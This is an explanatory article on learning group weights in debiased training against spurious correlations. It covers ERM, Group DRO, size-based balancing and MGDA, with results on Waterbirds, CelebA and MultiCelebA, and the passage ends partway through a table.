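# Learning group weights by multi-objective optimisation in debiased training: the case for boosting groups with low loss

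## Spurious correlations, small groups and weighted losses

A spurious correlation is a link between a label and an irrelevant attribute that holds in the training data but not in general. For example, if most waterbirds in a set of training photographs appear in front of water, a classifier can learn to sort birds by background and then fail on waterbirds that stand on land. Debiased training methods try to prevent this. Many of them divide the training data into groups by whether the examples fit the correlation, and give each group's loss its own weight, so that the few examples that break the correlation count for more than their share of the data.

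The weights are hard to choose. The usual rule gives more weight to groups with high training loss. In *Improving Robustness to Multiple Spurious Correlations by Multi-Objective Optimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) instead learn the weights during training, and their procedure in effect raises the weight of groups with low training loss. They argue that low loss is often a sign of a small group that the model has overfit, meaning that it fits the group's training images but fails on new ones.

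### How ordinary training picks up a shortcut

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the model parameters that minimise the average loss over all training examples. The loss on an example is high when the model gives the right label a low probability, and close to zero when the model is confidently right. A model can lower the average loss by using a feature that determines the label or one that merely tends to accompany it. If 95% of the birds have the expected background, a model that detects water gets a low loss on nearly all the data.

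That leaves the exceptions, which a large neural network can memorise, meaning that it fits them individually without learning features that carry over to new examples. The network could instead rely on the bird itself and memorise the few photographs where the bird is hard to make out. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, argue that training tends towards whichever solution requires less memorisation. The network therefore learns the shortcut when the examples that fit the correlation are a large majority and the spurious feature is a cleaner signal than the real one. In their simulations, larger models did worse on the minority, and this effect disappeared when they made the groups equal in size or replaced the spurious features with noise.

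Networks also learn some features more easily than others. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, built training sets in which several attributes predict the label perfectly, so the data give no statistical reason to use one over another. They then tested the networks on images where the attributes disagree. On simple drawn shapes, colour was by far the strongest cue for all three architectures they tried. On photographs of faces, the strongest cue was ethnicity, followed by gender and then age. They argue that this happens because far more settings of a network's parameters implement a simple cue than a complicated one, so training is more likely to find a simple one.

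Average accuracy is a poor way to detect any of this. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained standard networks with ERM on two image datasets and one text dataset. They compared average test accuracy with worst-group accuracy, the test accuracy of the group on which the model does worst. Each group is one combination of label and attribute, such as waterbirds on land.

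| Dataset | Label | Spurious attribute | Smallest training group | Average test accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 56 of 4,795 | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | Hair colour | Gender | 1,387 of 162,770 | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | 1,521 of 206,175 | 82.5% | 65.7% |

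The smallest group in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, is blond men. They make up under 1% of the training images, so on test data with the same mix a model could get every one of them wrong and lose less than a percentage point of average accuracy. (The hair-colour task remains in use: *HSFM* (2026), which proposes a newer debiasing method, calls CelebA a standard benchmark for this problem.)

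The same models classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly even in their worst group. Their problem was that they generalised poorly to new data from that group. The generalisation gap measures this as a group's test loss minus its training loss, and it can differ greatly between groups. The CelebA model's average accuracy fell from 100.0% in training to 94.8% on test data, while its accuracy in the worst group fell from 99.9% to 41.1%.

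### MultiCelebA: two spurious correlations at once

Each dataset in the table has one spurious correlation. Kim and colleagues built MultiCelebA to study the effect of having more than one. The task is to predict whether the person in a photograph has high cheekbones, and the spurious attributes are gender and age. In the training data, most people with high cheekbones are female and most are young, while most people with low cheekbones are male and most are old.

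An example is bias-guiding if it agrees with a spurious correlation and bias-conflicting if it breaks it. With two correlations, one for gender and one for age, there are four groups, each named with two letters. The first letter is G if the example is bias-guiding for gender and C if it is bias-conflicting, and the second letter gives the same information for age. A photograph of an old woman with high cheekbones is in group GC. Each group contains examples with both labels.

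| Group | High cheekbones | Low cheekbones | Images | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GG | 44,582 young women | 16,220 old men | 60,802 | 90.8% |
| GC | 2,200 old women | 800 young men | 3,000 | 4.5% |
| CG | 2,200 young men | 800 old women | 3,000 | 4.5% |
| CC | 110 old men | 40 young women | 150 | 0.22% |

The photographs are real, but Kim and colleagues made the correlations artificially strong by subsampling the CelebA training set until 95.3% of the images were bias-guiding for gender and 95.3% for age, which left 66,952 images. CC is so small because its images must conflict with both biases, and 4.7% of 4.7% is 0.22%. Those 150 images are the only ones in which neither shortcut gives the right answer, so they are the most informative images in the dataset for learning to recognise the cheekbone label.

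From CelebA's 40 annotated attributes, Kim and colleagues first picked gender and age, then took high cheekbones as the label. They then adapted a test from Scimeca and colleagues to check that a network would use gender and age as shortcuts. They trained a ResNet18, a fairly small standard image network, on GG images only, where gender, age and cheekbones all predict the label perfectly. On images where the three disagree, the network's predictions matched gender and age better than they matched cheekbones. An earlier workshop version, *Removing Multiple Biases through the Lens of Multi-task Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2023), adds that a network trained with ERM on the cheekbone task relies on gender first and age second.

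A correlation counts as spurious here only if most examples of one class have one value of the attribute and most examples of the other class have a different value. Kim and colleagues looked for this pattern in CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, and did not find it. Toxic comments mention gender, race and religion more often than non-toxic ones do, but each of these attributes is absent from most comments in both classes. This weaker association is not enough to make a dataset suitable for their purpose.

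### Group losses and group weights

Write $\ell_i(\theta)$ for the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on training example $i$, and $n_g$ for the number of training examples in group $g$. The group loss is the average over the group's examples:

$$L_g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell_i(\theta).$$

A weighted objective adds up the group losses after multiplying each by its group weight $w_g$:

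$$L(\theta) = \sum_g w_g\, L_g(\theta), \qquad w_g \ge 0, \qquad \sum_g w_g = 1.$$

ERM is the special case in which each group's weight is its share of the training examples, $w_g = n_g/n$, because the weighted sum of the group losses then equals the average loss over all $n$ examples. On MultiCelebA, this gives GG a weight of 0.908 and CC a weight of 150/66,952, or about 1/446. An unweighted average of the four group losses gives each group a weight of 1/4.

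Suppose that a change to the parameters makes the model rely more on gender and age, which lowers the GG loss by 0.01 and raises the CC loss by 1, with the other two groups' losses unchanged. (The numbers are invented, but a shortcut produces this kind of trade-off.) Under ERM the objective changes by −0.01 × 0.908 + 1 × 0.00224, or about −0.007, so training will move in the direction of the change. With equal weights the objective rises by about 0.25, so training will move away from it.

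The gradient of the objective is likewise the sum of the group gradients, each multiplied by its group weight, so under ERM the direction that would most help CC has a weight of 1/446 in the update.

Equal group weights imply very unequal weights for individual images. Under ERM, each image has a weight of 1/66,952 in the objective. When the four groups count equally, an image in CC has a weight of 1/600, about 112 times its weight under ERM, and an image in GG has about 1/243,000. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) write this scheme differently, dividing each example's loss by its group's share of the data. On MultiCelebA, that gives the sum of the four group losses, which is four times their average and so has its minimum at the same parameters.

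### Group-balanced sampling

Each update to the network uses a small random batch of the training data, and the batch losses estimate the losses on the full training set. How the batch is drawn matters a good deal for a group as small as CC.

Kim and colleagues use batches of 512 images on MultiCelebA. If the images were drawn at random from the whole training set, a batch would contain on average 1.1 images from CC, and nearly a third of batches would contain none. One could still multiply the CC loss by a large weight, but the estimate of that loss would rest on one or two faces and vary widely from batch to batch.

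Group-balanced sampling draws the same number of examples from every group in each batch. A batch of 512 split evenly among four groups has 128 images from each, enough for a usable estimate of every group's loss. The average loss over the batch estimates the unweighted average of the group losses. To use other weights, one can compute the four losses separately and then weight them, as Kim and colleagues do, starting from a weight of 1/4 for each group. In their method, sampling determines how often the network trains on an image, and the weight separately determines how much the loss of that image's group counts.

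The drawback is that the network sees the same few images from small groups many times. At 128 images per batch, it takes about 475 batches to get through the 60,802 images of GG once, and in that time the network trains on each CC image about 405 times. Sampling repeats the same 110 old men with high cheekbones and adds no new ones. A network that trains on 150 faces that often can easily memorise them, and a memorised group has a low training loss even if its test loss is high.

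### Measuring accuracy by group

Test accuracy can be summarised in several ways, and the results can differ widely for a model that relies on a shortcut. In-distribution accuracy weights each group's accuracy by the group's share of the training data, so it is close to what a user would measure on more data of the same kind. Unbiased accuracy is the unweighted average of the groups' test accuracies, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest of these accuracies. A model that scores 80% in all four groups and a model that scores 100% in three and 20% in the fourth have the same unbiased accuracy, but their worst-group accuracies are 80% and 20%. Kim and colleagues mostly report unbiased accuracy on MultiCelebA, together with the four group accuracies.

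High cheekbones are nearly three times as common as low ones in every training group, so Kim and colleagues compute the accuracy for each label within a group and average the two. A model that always answers "high" therefore scores 50% in every group, the same as random guessing. A model that uses only gender would score 100% on GG and GC and 0% on CG and CC. One that uses only age would score 100% on GG and CG and 0% on GC and CC.

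ERM on MultiCelebA gives the following test accuracies:

| In-distribution | GG | GC | CG | CC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 97.0% | 98.2% | 89.2% | 58.2% | 19.0% |

The model has learned both shortcuts and relies more on gender. Accuracy averages 93.7% over the two groups that fit the gender correlation and 38.6% over the two that break it, a difference of 55 points, compared with 24 points for age. Accuracy on CC is 19.0%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so on most of these faces the model gives the wrong answer that gender and age suggest. The in-distribution accuracy of 97.0% barely reflects these errors, since raising CC accuracy from 19% to 100% would increase the size-weighted average by less than a fifth of a point.

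Based on the four group figures, this model's unbiased accuracy is 66.2%, which does not match the 63.8% printed in the paper. The 2023 workshop paper reports a different ERM result, with 91.0% on GG, 30.3% on CC and an unbiased accuracy of 63.9%. Kim and colleagues chose the 2023 training settings, including when to stop, by worst-group accuracy on validation data, but exempted ERM from that rule in 2024. Even with the 2023 settings, which were chosen to benefit the worst group, ERM stayed well below chance on CC.

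## Weighting groups by size or by high loss

The simplest rules set group weights by group size alone. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), the best-known alternative, adjusts the weights during training to favour the groups with the highest training loss. Kim and colleagues start from the equal weights that the size-based rules produce, then adjust them in roughly the opposite direction to Group DRO.

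### Balancing groups by size

Inverse-frequency weighting divides the loss on each example by its group's share of the training data, so that all groups count equally. On MultiCelebA, each CC image gets a weight of 66,952/150, or about 446, and each GG image gets 66,952/60,802, or about 1.10. One CC image therefore counts as much as 405 GG images.

Upsampling, which includes group-balanced sampling, reaches the same objective by drawing examples from small groups more often. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) notes that the two approaches are equal in expectation for unbalanced labels, and the same holds for groups. Individual updates can still differ a lot, because ordinary random batches contain so few CC images. Sagawa and colleagues (2019) sampled every group with equal probability for their upweighting baseline, because an earlier comparison had found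 this more effective than similar methods.

Subsampling balances the groups by randomly discarding examples from the larger ones until every group is the size of the smallest. With one group for each combination of label and attribute, this leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds (4.7%) and 5,548 of the 162,770 in CelebA (3.4%). On MultiCelebA it would leave 600 images, or 320 if one also balanced the labels within each group, because CC contains only 40 young women with low cheekbones.

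In a large network, training on a balanced subset can work better than reweighting, even though it discards data. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained networks of increasing width on CelebA with inverse-frequency weights. The narrowest network had an error of 12.4% on its worst training group and 25.6% on its worst test group. As the width grew, the training error fell to zero and the worst-group test error rose above 60%. They also found that a large model trained on a balanced subset, with less than 5% of the data, did about as well as a small model trained on all of it.

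A plausible reason is that subsampling removes the correlation from the data. In a balanced subset of CelebA, gender no longer predicts hair colour, so a network that relies on gender would have to memorise half of the images. Reweighting keeps the full dataset, where the shortcut works for most images and the network has to memorise only the few exceptions.

Theory also supports balancing for a simpler model, a linear classifier that separates the labels by the widest possible margin. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that balancing lowers this classifier's worst-group error when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. The position of the boundary depends on the most extreme examples, and a large group tends to contain more extreme examples than a small one because it has more examples overall.

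### How well simple balancing works

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared these rules with Group DRO on four datasets. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of training settings and ran each five times. They then chose the settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

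| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Group-balanced sampling | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Subsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO has the best average only because of MultiNLI. Over the other three datasets, Group DRO and group-balanced sampling both average 81.3% and subsampling averages 82.2%. The three methods do not differ significantly on any of these datasets. Balancing only the two or three labels, which requires no knowledge of the spurious attribute, averages 76.2% over all four datasets with resampling and 69.6% with subsampling.

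Idrissi and colleagues suspect that MultiNLI is different because its spurious correlation is mild. The spurious feature is a negation word in the second sentence, and only about 7% of the training pairs have one, so a model has to learn other features anyway. Balancing the groups then sacrifices a lot of data, or a lot of training on the larger groups, to remove a correlation that was doing limited harm. Group DRO can make a smaller adjustment, because its weights depend on the model's loss on each group.

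The ERM scores in the table are far higher than the 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA that Sagawa and colleagues (2019) found after training to convergence. Much of the difference arises because Idrissi and colleagues used group labels in the validation set to choose the settings. When they chose by average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels, ERM lost 15.6 points and group-balanced sampling lost 17.2. Both losses are larger than the 7-point difference between ERM and Group DRO in the table, so on these datasets a validation set with group labels raised the scores more than a better rule for the weights did.

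The methods also differ in how much they depend on regularisation, meaning anything that stops a network from fitting its training data too closely. Idrissi and colleagues repeated the comparison without early stopping and with only a weak penalty on large parameters. Group-balanced sampling lost 12 points, Group DRO lost 10.3, and subsampling lost only 1.5. Subsampling also took a median of 5 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 33 for group-balanced sampling and 39 for Group DRO.

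Stopping early makes group-balanced sampling behave a little like subsampling. If one draws from a group of $N$ examples $k$ times with replacement, the expected number of different examples is

$$N\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{N}\right)^{k}\right).$$

For example, 40,000 draws from the 71,629 women in CelebA who are not blond would reach about 43% of them. The same number of draws from the 1,387 blond men would repeat each man about 29 times. If training stops at this point, the network has learned from only part of the large group. Longer training eventually covers the whole of the large group, but it also repeats the small group even more.

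Size-based balancing remains a common baseline, but recent comparisons do not always test it under the same conditions as other methods. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists 87.6% for group-balanced sampling and 91.4% for Group DRO on Waterbirds. The first figure matches the result from Idrissi and colleagues, and the second matches the result from Sagawa and colleagues (2019), who tuned their models differently. When Idrissi and colleagues gave both methods the same tuning budget, Group DRO scored half a point lower than group-balanced sampling.

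Several newer studies need no labels for the spurious attribute in the training data:

- *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8% by rebalancing groups that an algorithm had inferred, even though its detector flagged about twice as many examples as really belonged to the minority. This was a single run on a single dataset.
- *SAGE* (2026) retrained only the last layer of a network, on data balanced across inferred groups. Balanced real images gave 80.8% on Waterbirds and 69.0% on CelebA, while the same number of artificially generated images gave 85.9% and 79.5%. The paper blames the difference on chance in which real images survive the subsampling.
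- *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) does not balance groups. It gives each example its own weight, based on how well the example fits a reference distribution, and reports that this matches or beats several methods that use group labels in training.

The results from *SAGE* suggest that equalising group sizes is not enough. Its two training sets were balanced in the same way, but their results differed by 5 points on one dataset and 10 on the other because they contained different images. Even when a small group has the right weight, its examples can be too few or too unrepresentative.

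### Group DRO

Equal weights do not guarantee equal losses, since some groups are harder to fit than others. Group DRO instead looks for the parameters that make the highest group loss as low as possible:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta).$$

One can write the same problem with group weights:

$$\min_\theta \max_{w} \sum_g w_g L_g(\theta), \qquad w_g \ge 0, \qquad \sum_g w_g = 1.$$

The two forms agree because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when the worst group has all the weight. The word "distributionally" fits the second form because each choice of weights describes a possible mixture of the groups in future data, and the method minimises the loss under the worst mixture.

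Putting all the weight on the worst group at every step would make the training jump from group to group. Sagawa and colleagues (2019) found that an earlier algorithm of this kind could be unstable. Their algorithm changes the weights gradually, by multiplying each one by the exponential of a step size $\eta$ times the group's loss and then rescaling the weights so that they add up to one:

$$w_g \leftarrow \frac{w_g\, e^{\eta L_g(\theta)}}{\sum_h w_h\, e^{\eta L_h(\theta)}}.$$

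The algorithm then takes an ordinary gradient step on the model parameters using the new weights, and repeats the two steps. The published version draws one example at a time and updates the weights from that example's loss, but in practice the algorithm uses small batches. The extra computation adds less than 5% to the training time.

Here is one update with four equal weights, a step size of 0.1 and invented losses for the groups in MultiCelebA:

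| Group | Training loss | Old weight | Multiplier | New weight | Weight after ten updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GG | 0.1 | 0.250 | 1.010 | 0.232 | 0.090 |
| GC | 0.3 | 0.250 | 1.030 | 0.237 | 0.110 |
| CG | 0.9 | 0.250 | 1.094 | 0.251 | 0.200 |
| CC | 2.0 | 0.250 | 1.221 | 0.280 | 0.601 |

The four multipliers average 1.089, so a group gains weight if its multiplier is above that and loses weight if it is below. The last column assumes the losses stay the same for ten updates. In real training, CC's loss would fall as its weight rose, and the weights would shift more slowly as the losses came closer together.

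This update depends only on the differences between the groups' losses. If every group's loss rises by the same amount, every multiplier grows by the same factor, which the rescaling cancels. Each update multiplies the ratio of group $g$'s weight to group $h$'s by $e^{\eta (L_g - L_h)}$.

Sagawa and colleagues (2019) prove that the algorithm converges when the loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the parameters, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of updates. The guarantee does not cover neural networks, because their losses are non-convex.

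Whether fixed weights can reproduce the Group DRO solution also depends on convexity. If the losses are convex, there is always some set of fixed weights for which the Group DRO solution also minimises the weighted loss. Sagawa and colleagues (2019) show that this can fail for non-convex losses, using an example with two data points and one parameter. The lowest possible worst-case loss in the example is 0.6, but minimising the weighted loss gives a worst-case loss of 1.0 whatever the weights. Even where good weights exist, finding them is as hard as solving the original problem, so weighting by inverse group size is only a rule of thumb.

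### When every training loss is close to zero

The update depends on differences in training loss, which a large network can nearly eliminate by fitting all its training data. In the example above, the losses of GG and CC differ by 1.9, so the ratio between their weights doubles in about four updates. If the losses differed by only 0.001, doubling the ratio would take about 6,900 updates, so the weights would barely change, whatever the test losses were.

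The objective has the same problem. A model with zero loss on every training example is already optimal for both ERM and Group DRO, so neither method has any reason to prefer one such model over another, even if one relies on the background and the other on the bird. (Weights can also lose their influence on what a large network learns, which is a separate difficulty.)

Sagawa and colleagues (2019) tested this by training the same networks with weak and strong regularisation. They mainly used an ℓ2 penalty, which adds $\lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the objective and so discourages large parameters. For their image network, they raised $\lambda$ from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, which stopped the network from fitting every training image. In a separate test, they kept the usual penalty but stopped after one pass through the data, instead of the standard 300 passes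 on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Regularisation | Dataset | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | CelebA | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
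| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |

With standard regularisation, Group DRO has the same worst-group test accuracy as ERM on CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues (2019) conclude that it brings no improvement in this setting, but their figures for Waterbirds show a gain of 17 points. The gain may have arisen because the weights still affected training before the losses reached zero.

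Strong regularisation makes ERM worse. The network can no longer fit everything, and ERM minimises the average loss, so it fits the smallest groups poorly. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds falls to 35.7% even on the training images. Group DRO shifts weight to these groups because their loss is now much higher than that of the others. Regularisation also narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, so good training accuracy in the worst group carries over to new images.

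The right kind of regularisation depends on the model. On MultiNLI, ℓ2 penalties did not help the language model that Sagawa and colleagues (2019) used, but stopping training after three passes instead of twenty did. With early stopping, Group DRO reached 77.7% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 66.0% for ERM.

Improving worst-group accuracy usually lowers average accuracy. In a wider search over settings, Group DRO had an average accuracy of 93.5% on Waterbirds, against 97.0% for ERM. Seo and Han (2025), in *Re-Evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, also observe that this trade-off is common, and they propose a way to adjust it after training.

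Group DRO also needs group labels, though they can be imperfect. In another CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) replaced gender with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, about 8 points below the result with the correct groups but more than twice the 37.8% that ERM reached with the same strong penalty.

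A harder case is a group so small that the network memorises it before the others. Suppose the training loss is 0.05 for CC and 0.20 for GG. With a step size of 0.1, each update shrinks CC's weight by about 1.5% relative to GG's, and after 100 such updates the ratio is 22% of its original value. This would be sensible if CC were the easier group, but harmful if its low loss came from memorising 150 faces. Kim and colleagues argue that this happens on data with several spurious correlations, and that a strong ℓ2 penalty did not prevent it in their experiments. They use this to explain why Group DRO scored slightly below plain upweighting on MultiCelebA.

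### A correction for group size

Regularisation narrows the generalisation gap but does not make it equal across groups. In the Waterbirds model that Sagawa and colleagues (2019) trained with Group DRO and a strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data in the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower in the largest.

A group's generalisation gap is unknown during training, so Sagawa and colleagues (2019) add a rough estimate of it to the group's training loss. The estimate is a constant $C$ divided by the square root of the group's size:

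$$\min_\theta \max_g \left\{ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}.$$

The square root comes from statistical learning theory, where bounds on the generalisation gap often shrink at this rate as the sample grows. The correction is useless in ERM, where it would only add a constant to the average loss, but in Group DRO it changes which group counts as the worst.

On Waterbirds the best value was $C = 2$. The correction is 2/√56, or 0.27, for the smallest group and 2/√3,498, or 0.03, for the largest. The difference of 0.23 is constant throughout training, so the weights keep shifting towards the small group even when both training losses are close to zero.

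With the correction, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. CelebA's groups are much larger, so the same value of $C$ makes about a fifth as much difference between the smallest and largest groups, and the generalisation gaps were already more even.

The correction may account for much of Group DRO's advantage over upweighting on Waterbirds. In their main comparison, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) report 91.4% for Group DRO and 88.0% for upweighting, but their search for the best Group DRO model included different values of $C$. Without the correction, Group DRO scored 84.6% with a strong penalty and 86.0% with early stopping, both below upweighting, though the comparison is inexact because those models had less tuning. On CelebA, uncorrected Group DRO with either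 a strong penalty or early stopping beat upweighting, which scored 83.3%.

The constant $C$ has to be chosen using validation data with group labels. If it is too large, small groups improve at the expense of large ones, as happened on Waterbirds at $C = 4$. Tuning is also unusually easy on Waterbirds, because Sagawa and colleagues (2019) built its validation set with as many waterbirds on land as on water. They warn that tuning would probably be harder and noisier on a validation set as skewed as the training data. For a dataset like MultiCelebA, such a set would contain very few CC images.

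With this term, Group DRO already accounts for the training losses of small groups being too optimistic. At $C = 2$, a group of 56 images with a training loss of 0.10 counts as worse off than a group of 3,498 with a training loss of 0.30, so the group with the lower loss gains weight. But the correction depends only on size and is the same whether or not the network has memorised the group. Between two groups of equal size, the one with the higher training loss still gains weight. The method of Kim and colleagues has no term for size and relies on low loss to identify the small groups.

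## Group losses as several objectives: Pareto stationarity and the shortest combined gradient

A weighted objective combines the group losses into one number, so someone has to choose the weights first. Multi-objective optimisation keeps the losses separate and searches for models that no other model beats on every group. Kim and colleagues base their method on one such technique, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which computes new weights at each step from the groups' gradients. MGDA tends to give the most weight to groups with short gradients, which are often the groups with low loss.

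### Pareto optimality and the minimax Pareto solution

One model dominates another if its loss is no higher in any group and is lower in at least one. A model is Pareto-optimal if no available model dominates it, which means that no group can gain without another losing. Suppose that only three models are available, with these invented losses:

| Model | GG | GC | CG | CC | Highest loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
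| A | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Model B dominates C. A has lower losses than B on GG and GC but higher losses on CG and CC, so neither dominates the other and both are Pareto-optimal. B is the minimax Pareto solution, the Pareto-optimal model whose highest group loss is lowest. Group DRO's objective depends only on the highest group loss, so it is the same for B and C.

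The idea comes from fairness research. In *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) treat each demographic group's expected loss as a separate objective, in tasks such as predicting deaths in intensive care. They object to models like C, which equalise losses by making the better-off groups worse off without helping anyone, and they call this unnecessary harm.

If all the weights are positive, a model that minimises the weighted sum of group losses must be Pareto-optimal, since any model that dominated it would have a lower sum. The converse requires convexity. Martinez and colleagues show that if the losses and the set of available classifiers are convex, every Pareto-optimal classifier minimises the weighted sum for some choice of weights. They argue that neural networks roughly meet this condition, because a large enough network can reproduce the average of two other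 networks' outputs. Finding the minimax Pareto solution then reduces to finding the right weights.

Their definition uses the expected loss over a whole population. Kim and colleagues apply the same term to training losses and require only local Pareto optimality.

### Pareto-stationary points

To verify that a network is Pareto-optimal, one would have to compare it with every other setting of its parameters. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Feed m Birds with One Scone*, note that this is out of reach for deep networks, whose losses are highly non-convex, so methods of this kind aim for Pareto-stationary points instead. The parameters $\theta$ are Pareto-stationary if some weighted average of the group gradients is zero:

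$$\sum_g w_g \nabla L_g(\theta) = 0, \qquad w_g \ge 0, \qquad \sum_g w_g = 1.$$

With two groups, this means that the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or that at least one of them is zero.

An equivalent condition is that no small step lowers every group's loss to first order, that is, when one approximates each loss by its slope. If the weighted average of the gradients is zero, then the weighted average of the slopes is zero in any direction, so the slopes cannot all be negative. The converse follows from the proof for MGDA below.

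If the losses are smooth, every Pareto-optimal point is Pareto-stationary. A Pareto-stationary point may not be Pareto-optimal, even when the losses are convex, so Quinton and Rey (2024), in *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization*, call convergence to such a point "a rather weak guarantee".

### The shortest combined gradient

Désidéri (2012), in *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization*, showed how to find a direction that lowers all the losses at once, and proved that repeated steps in such directions lead to a Pareto-stationary point. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, adapted the algorithm to neural networks that learn several tasks. In one test, they treated each of the 40 attributes in CelebA as a separate task.

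At each step, MGDA chooses the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

$$\min_{w} \Big\lVert \sum_g w_g \nabla L_g(\theta) \Big\rVert^2, \qquad w_g \ge 0, \qquad \sum_g w_g = 1.$$

The possible combined gradients for two groups lie on the line segment between the two gradients, and for three groups they fill a triangle. MGDA picks the point nearest to zero, which is the shortest combined gradient $v$. If $v = 0$, the parameters are Pareto-stationary by definition. Otherwise, a small step in the direction $-v$ lowers every group's loss.

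To prove this, take any group $h$ and move a fraction $t$ of the way from $v$ to that group's gradient. The result is another possible combined gradient, so it cannot be shorter than $v$:

$$\lVert v + t(\nabla L_h - v) \rVert^2 \ge \lVert v \rVert^2.$$

Expanding the left side, cancelling $\lVert v \rVert^2$ and dividing by $t$ gives

$$2\, v \cdot (\nabla L_h - v) + t\, \lVert \nabla L_h - v \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

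This holds however small $t$ is, so the first term cannot be negative, and therefore

$$v \cdot \nabla L_h \ge \lVert v \rVert^2.$$

A step from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta v$ changes the loss of group $h$ by about $-\eta\, v \cdot \nabla L_h$. The loss therefore falls by at least $\eta \lVert v \rVert^2$ to first order.

The same inequality explains which groups get weight. The MGDA-weighted average of $v \cdot \nabla L_h$ over the groups is $v \cdot v$, or $\lVert v \rVert^2$. No group is below this average, so every group with a positive weight is exactly at it. The losses of these groups all fall at the same rate, and the losses of groups with zero weight fall at least as fast. Quinton and Rey describe MGDA as maximising the smallest improvement. MGDA gives weight to the groups whose losses are hardest to lower, however high or low those losses are, whereas Group DRO raises the weight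 of the group with the highest loss.

This property is attractive for debiased training because a step towards a shortcut usually helps some groups and harms others, a conflict that Kim and colleagues treat as a sign of bias. MGDA rules out any such step, even if the gain for GG is large and the harm to CC is small. But it still allows a step towards a shortcut if the step lowers every group's loss. For example, a single step can lower the GG loss by making the model rely more on gender, and lower the CC loss by helping the model memorise a few faces.

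MGDA needs a separate gradient for each group, so the time and memory it requires grow with the number of groups. Chen and colleagues developed their method to avoid this overhead in large industrial systems. The overhead is more manageable with four groups. The minimisation uses only the gradients' lengths and the dot products between them, which is ten numbers for four groups, however many parameters the network has.

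### Why short gradients get most of the weight

With two groups, one can solve the problem directly. Let $a$ be the longer gradient, $b$ the shorter, and $w$ the weight of $b$. The combined gradient is $a + w(b - a)$, and its squared length is a quadratic function of $w$ with its minimum at

$$w = \frac{a \cdot (a - b)}{\lVert a - b \rVert^2}.$$

If the formula gives a value above 1, the best allowed weight is 1. Sener and Koltun use this solution as a step in their method for handling more tasks.

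Suppose that $a$ has length 1 and $b$ has length 0.1. If they are at right angles, $a \cdot b = 0$ and the weight of the short gradient is 1/1.01, or 0.99. If they point in opposite directions, $a \cdot b = -0.1$ and the weight is 1.1/1.21, or 0.91. If they point in the same direction, the formula gives 0.9/0.81, or 1.11, which is clipped to 1. The table compares the results with those of equal weights. The last four columns show how much each group's loss falls, to first order, per unit of step size.

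| Directions | Weight of short gradient | Length of combined gradient | Long group, MGDA | Short group, MGDA | Long group, equal weights | Short group, equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orthogonal | 0.99 | 0.0995 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.50 | 0.005 |
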